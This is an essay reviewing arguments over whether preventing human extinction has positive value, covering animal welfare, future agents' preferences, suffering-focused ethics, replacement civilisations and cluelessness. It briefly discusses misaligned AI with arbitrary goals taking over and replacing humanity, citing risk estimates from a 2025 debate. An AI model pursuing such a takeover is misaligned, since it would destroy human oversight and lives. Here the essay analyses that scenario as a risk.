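They first ask what would happen if humanity settled space much as it is today and took its animals along. They argue that human lives are probably good on average, since most people report being content. Farmed animals' lives are probably bad, because 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. They are much less sure about wild animals, but they suspect that most small animals live briefly and die painfully. Insects and spiders alone outnumber humans by somewhere between 100 million and 10 billion to one.

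The total depends on how much each animal counts. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the future is good if animals count in proportion to their neurons and bad if they count in proportion to the square root of their neurons. Taking the square root shrinks the differences between species, so an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. A hundred million such animals then count as much as 100,000 humans instead of 100.

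Changing other assumptions, such as the chance that humanity will eventually improve wild animals' lives, could reverse the sign again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right to draw no conclusion from the model, because it projects 200 years of industrial history onto a future that could last 500 million years on Earth alone. Someone projecting moral progress forward from the 1920s would probably not have predicted the growth of factory farming.

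### What future agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's more general argument starts from the power that future agents will have. If those agents can shape the world as they like, its value depends largely on what they want. Future agents' preferences could be parallel to our reflected preferences (the same), orthogonal (indifferent to what we care about) or anti-parallel (seeking exactly what we want to avoid).

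Agents who reflect on ethics should end up closer to parallel than to anti-parallel, because they will have more time and knowledge for the task than we do. Agents who don't reflect, such as an AI with arbitrary goals, will probably be orthogonal, because there are far more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. For example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips is indifferent to flourishing lives.

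Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the future can have positive expected value even if most possible futures aren't good. They expect the bad futures to be less bad than the good futures are good, because agents in good futures spend a lot of resources deliberately creating things we value, while hardly anyone in bad futures spends resources deliberately creating suffering. They conclude that space settlement has positive expected value on a majority of views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not an overwhelming majority.

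This is a good reason to expect little deliberate cruelty but a weaker reason to expect little suffering, because people also harm others to get things they want. They created factory farming for meat and slavery for labour, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that both harmed their victims more than they benefited everyone else. Future agents might harm digital workers in the same way, much as Gloor feared a superintelligent AI might.

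They reply that even a little concern for welfare could do a lot of good, because minds designed to be happy could gain far more welfare from the same resources than minds designed for a task would lose. Suppose, with made-up figures, that agents spend 1% of their resources on the happiest minds they can make and 50% on workers that suffer mildly. The future is good overall only if a unit of resources spent on happiness creates more than 50 times as much welfare as a unit spent on workers destroys. That is possible, since brains did not evolve to maximize happiness, but nobody knows the real ratio.

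The reply is weaker still for anyone who thinks a good life needs friendship, knowledge and contact with reality as well as pleasure. On that view, agents have to get many things right at once to create much value, while intense pain is bad by itself. Someone who holds this view might consider a galaxy of minds that feel only pleasure nearly worthless, but a galaxy of suffering minds a catastrophe. This objection is much weaker if simple pleasure can cancel simple pain, even when it falls short of the best life.

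### Suffering that nothing can offset

Some suffering-focused views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, even if happy lives outnumber tormented ones by a million to one. A settled galaxy would almost certainly contain some extreme suffering, so on these views parallel preferences can't support the argument unless future agents share the same view and act on it.

One argument for the view that some suffering is too bad to outweigh is that the alternative implies what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If enough happiness can offset any suffering, then a world of wonderful lives with no suffering is worse than some world full of tormented people, as long as that world also has enough lives that are barely worth living. Many people find this conclusion harder to accept than the idea that some suffering can't be outweighed.

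On the other side, people often accept small risks of horrible harm for modest benefits. Walking to the shops carries some tiny chance of being kidnapped and tortured, and few people think it irrational to go. Defenders of the suffering-focused view can answer that humans reason badly about tiny probabilities, so their habits are weak evidence. That is fair, but a view on which nobody should ever walk to the shops is also hard to accept. Neither side's argument justifies much confidence, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that this part of their case fails for strongly suffering-focused views.

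### What might replace humanity

Besides a misaligned AI, extraterrestrials or another intelligent species that evolves on Earth could settle our part of space after humanity's extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of these successors to be worse than humanity by our standards, because the preferences we would hold after reflection probably depend partly on human culture and human brains.

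This matters more to pessimists than to optimists. Suppose a pessimist expects a human future to contain 40 units of good and 60 of bad, while an optimist expects the reverse. Suppose also that if humanity dies out, there is a 30% chance that another civilisation settles space, with half as much good and bad in total. The table shows the value of survival compared with extinction, calculated from these invented inputs using the formula in a footnote of the essay.

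| | No replacement | Replacement has half our ratio of good to bad | Replacement has 90% of our ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | −20 | −12.5 | −16.3 |
| Optimist | 20 | 22.1 | 17.8 |

The pessimist's estimate of the value of survival rises in both cases, because the pessimist considers any civilisation with a worse balance than ours bad. The optimist's estimate can rise or fall. It falls slightly if the replacement is good but less good than humanity, because the replacement would make up for part of the loss from extinction.

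But the pessimist still prefers extinction. Even if the replacement contained nothing but suffering, the figure would rise only to −5. To change the pessimist's mind, the replacement's harm, multiplied by the chance that it appears, must exceed humanity's. If that chance is 30%, the replacement must be more than 3.3 times as bad as humanity. A species that needed millions of years to evolve would also reach less of the universe, so it would have to be even worse within the part it reached.

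The chance that another civilisation would replace ours is disputed. Andreas Mogensen, in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), found it reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces a technological culture like ours. If so, nothing similar would be likely to follow a pandemic that killed all humans but spared most other life. Maxime Riché, in a post listed under EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), argued instead that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the cosmic resources humanity would otherwise use. If they also used them about as well as we would, our survival would have at most 16% of the value it seemed to have, whether that value is positive or negative. This would weaken optimists' case for making extinction a priority.

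We also can't easily tell whether humans are better than the civilisations that might otherwise take over our part of space. Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, gives reasons on both sides. A civilisation capable of expanding this far might well be wiser than ours. But the civilisations that spread furthest may be the ones that care most about spreading, and worrying about the suffering this causes would slow them down. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and, to some extent, to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Nobody can tell whether that record is better or worse than average, because we have only one technological species to study.

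The argument works best for extinction caused by misaligned AI. The AI that caused the extinction would also replace humanity, so a replacement is far more likely than in other extinction scenarios, and it wouldn't need millions of years to evolve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would prefer a future based on human values to one run by an AI with arbitrary goals. A pessimist could still hesitate, since an AI that doesn't care about conscious minds might create fewer of them than humanity would.

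### Relieving suffering that already exists

The universe might already contain things we would care about if we understood it better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that fundamental physics might involve some kind of experience, or that we might live in a simulation and be able to affect what lies outside it. They admit that these ideas look weird and put more weight on possibilities nobody has thought of yet. If those things include suffering, humanity's survival could be good even on a suffering-focused view, because our descendants might relieve it.

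They support this with a rough estimate, whose inputs they call "wild guesses". It considers only the resources that future agents spend on helping others by our standards or on deliberately doing the opposite:

1. There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about.
2. If it does, agents spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad there.
3. Agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposed ones.

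About 2.5% of these resources then go to opposed aims, and all of that share creates new suffering. Another 20% × 25%, or about 5%, goes to relieving existing suffering. So humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it creates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering for all those resources to relieve.

The result depends heavily on the third guess. If agents spend only 20 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposed ones, the benefit disappears. At ten to one, they create about twice as much suffering as they relieve. A civilisation with a ten-to-one ratio would still be fairly benevolent, and the ratio could easily be that low if some well-meant projects, such as filling new planets with wildlife, count as harmful on a suffering-focused view.

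A larger problem is that the estimate counts new suffering only when agents create it on purpose, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves think that some of the most discussed risks of astronomical suffering are side effects. If agents pursuing other goals caused as much suffering as would come from devoting just another 2.5% of these resources to creating it, the advantage would disappear.

The philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelty of nature on Earth, so even someone who cares only about suffering has a reason to want humanity to survive. But humans might instead preserve that cruelty and spread it, since many people want to protect wild nature as it is and settlers might take it to other planets. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with wildlife adds as much expected wild animal suffering as one more Earth.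 Pearce's argument shows that survival has a possible benefit for those who care only about suffering, but it gives little reason to think the benefit is larger than the risk.

### The side effects of preventing extinction

The last argument is that real projects do more than lower extinction risk, unlike the button Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine, which changes nothing else. Better defences against pandemics, for example, also prevent disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people and cause society to collapse without ending humanity. Such disasters are much more likely than extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing them has 50% as much long-term impact as preventing extinction.

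The figure rests on a worry, which Gloor shares, that a civilisation rebuilt after a collapse would be worse than ours. It might develop dangerous technology in an arms race, or lose the open institutions that have supported moral progress. Nobody understands very well what caused that progress, so nobody can be sure it would start again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that the researcher Paul Christiano disagrees. He thinks a civilisation that successfully rebuilt would recover most of Earth's potential for doing good.

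Suffering-focused writers also count the added chance of space settlement as a drawback, and Gloor tentatively judged that the benefit doesn't outweigh it. Brian Tomasik once thought reducing catastrophic risks was plausibly good even for people who care only about suffering. He later withdrew his support for work on risks other than AI, because some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed fairly likely to cause complete extinction relative to their chance of causing mere chaos.

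Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect work to prevent extinction to promote cooperation between countries, which should help humanity avoid wars and develop AI safely. This is plausible for treaties on nuclear weapons but less so for narrow technical projects, and they concede that targeted work has smaller and less certain effects on cooperation.

These benefits support particular projects rather than the prevention of extinction itself. Suppose a pessimist values a project's effect on extinction at −10 and its effect on cooperation at +15. They should support the project if the alternative is doing nothing, but should prefer one that promotes cooperation just as well without affecting extinction. The argument gives little support to projects that address risks that would kill either everyone or almost no one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude AI misalignment from the 50% estimate because they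 think it is more likely to cause extinction than a recoverable collapse.

They conclude that preventing extinction is positive in expectation on many moral views and extremely good on some. They think targeted work probably looks neutral or unexciting to someone who is strongly suffering-focused, sure of this view and at odds with most of humanity. That assessment seems too favorable to such work, because the arguments meant to persuade this person depend on guesses about aliens and undiscovered suffering, or on benefits that other projects could provide.

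### Whether anyone can tell

Some critics think we should suspend judgement about whether preventing extinction is good. Buhler lists more than a dozen questions that affect the answer, including how much animals matter, whether digital minds can suffer and who would replace us. Answering them takes judgement calls, by which Buhler means intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Judging dangers and neighbours correctly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but judging effects on the far future correctly did not, so Buhler concludes that we have no reason to trust these intuitions. In a follow-up, *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), he asks whether optimism about humanity's future might come from evolutionary pressure to have children rather than from insight.

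Buhler argues that the option value argument relies on judgement calls of its own, even though it might seem to avoid the problem by leaving the judgement to people who know more. It assumes that our descendants will be more confident than we are about whether survival is good, and that they will be right. It also assumes that the good done if they favour survival outweighs the harm done if they find that humanity should have died out earlier. The previous section's doubts about who will be in control apply to all of these assumptions.

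The evolutionary part of the argument is less convincing. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that it needs further premises, including that a belief is unjustified unless something in our past selected for getting such questions right. People hold justified beliefs about quantum physics, which evolution didn't select for getting right either, although they can test those beliefs by experiment. Beliefs about the far future can't be tested, which is a better reason to doubt them than their evolutionary origin. That reason also counts against pessimists, who rely on judgement calls as much as optimists do.

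Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to evolution. He argues that because we haven't thought of many of the possible futures, and can describe the others only roughly, any single number for an action's expected value would be arbitrary, so he uses a range. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details. If preventing extinction is worth anywhere from −20 to +30 compared with doing nothing, and nothing justifies choosing one figure within the range, then neither option is better.

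That doesn't make the two options equally good. If they were equal, adding a benefit of 1 to either option would make it the better choice. Here it would only move the range to between −19 and +31, and we still couldn't say which option is better. DiGiovanni likewise rejects the reply that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because not knowing whether their sum is positive or negative is different from knowing that it is zero.

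*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) sets out the main objections. One is that we have to choose anyway. DiGiovanni agrees, but says this gives us no impartial reason to choose one option over the other. Another is that our intuitions are probably at least slightly better than chance, which should be enough to break a tie. He replies that nobody has checked them against the far future, and that new considerations have often reversed earlier conclusions in this subject. The most difficult objection is that everyday decisions also involve rough models and unforeseen effects, yet people don't suspend judgement about those. DiGiovanni's answer is to suspend judgement only where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details. But people disagree about which choices are arbitrary, and someone who finds the paperclip argument persuasive may not think it arbitrary to assume a tilt towards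 good futures.

DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Even if he is right, honesty, compassion and other values can still guide action. Someone might also set aside the consequences nobody can assess and help people or animals now. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) reaches the compatible result that a strong form of ignorance about whether the long-term future is good on balance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

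### Survival or better futures

A person can think that preventing extinction is good but that other work is more valuable. From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum held a public debate on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation might not count as extinction. William MacAskill warned that most AI safety work would therefore fall on the "better futures" side of the question.

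The definition helps explain why participants in Tremlett's symposium gave different estimates of the risk. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return towards total extinction this century at perhaps 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere at about 90% unless governments stop AI development. He doubted that such an AI would count as life or matter morally, so he counted this outcome as total extinction even if the AI survived.

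MacAskill favoured work on better futures, mainly because so few people do it. Voters and officials already have strong reasons to avoid dying. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million for a statistical life, he calculated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Hardly anyone has a similar interest in how our descendants use distant galaxies. Other participants objected that the government designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact sum.

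Mogensen replied that extinction lasts forever, while changes to values and institutions may fade within a few generations. Work on better futures then has lasting effects only if something locks those changes in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

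The other main dispute was about whether anyone knows how to improve the long-term future. In *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025), David Manheim argued that this is much harder than reducing existential risk, because there is little evidence about what works and the long-term effects are so complex. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had made a similar point in 2018, though they weren't sure how large the difference was. MacAskill was more hopeful, noting in Tremlett's symposium, two days before Manheim's post, that work on AI takeover had also looked hopeless a decade earlier, until researchers found useful things to do. That precedent justifies exploring the area, but it is weaker evidence that the next project will succeed, since people remember the fields that became tractable better than the ones that didn't.

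Voters who explained their votes in the *Discussion Thread* also disagreed about whether preventing extinction is good. One preferred preventing extinction because more moral views recommend it than recommend any particular plan for shaping the future. Another thought the future was bad on its current course, so preventing extinction would only multiply the harm. A third had "genuinely no idea". Several participants doubted that people face a choice between preventing extinction and improving the future in practice, because few projects affect only survival or only the quality of the future.
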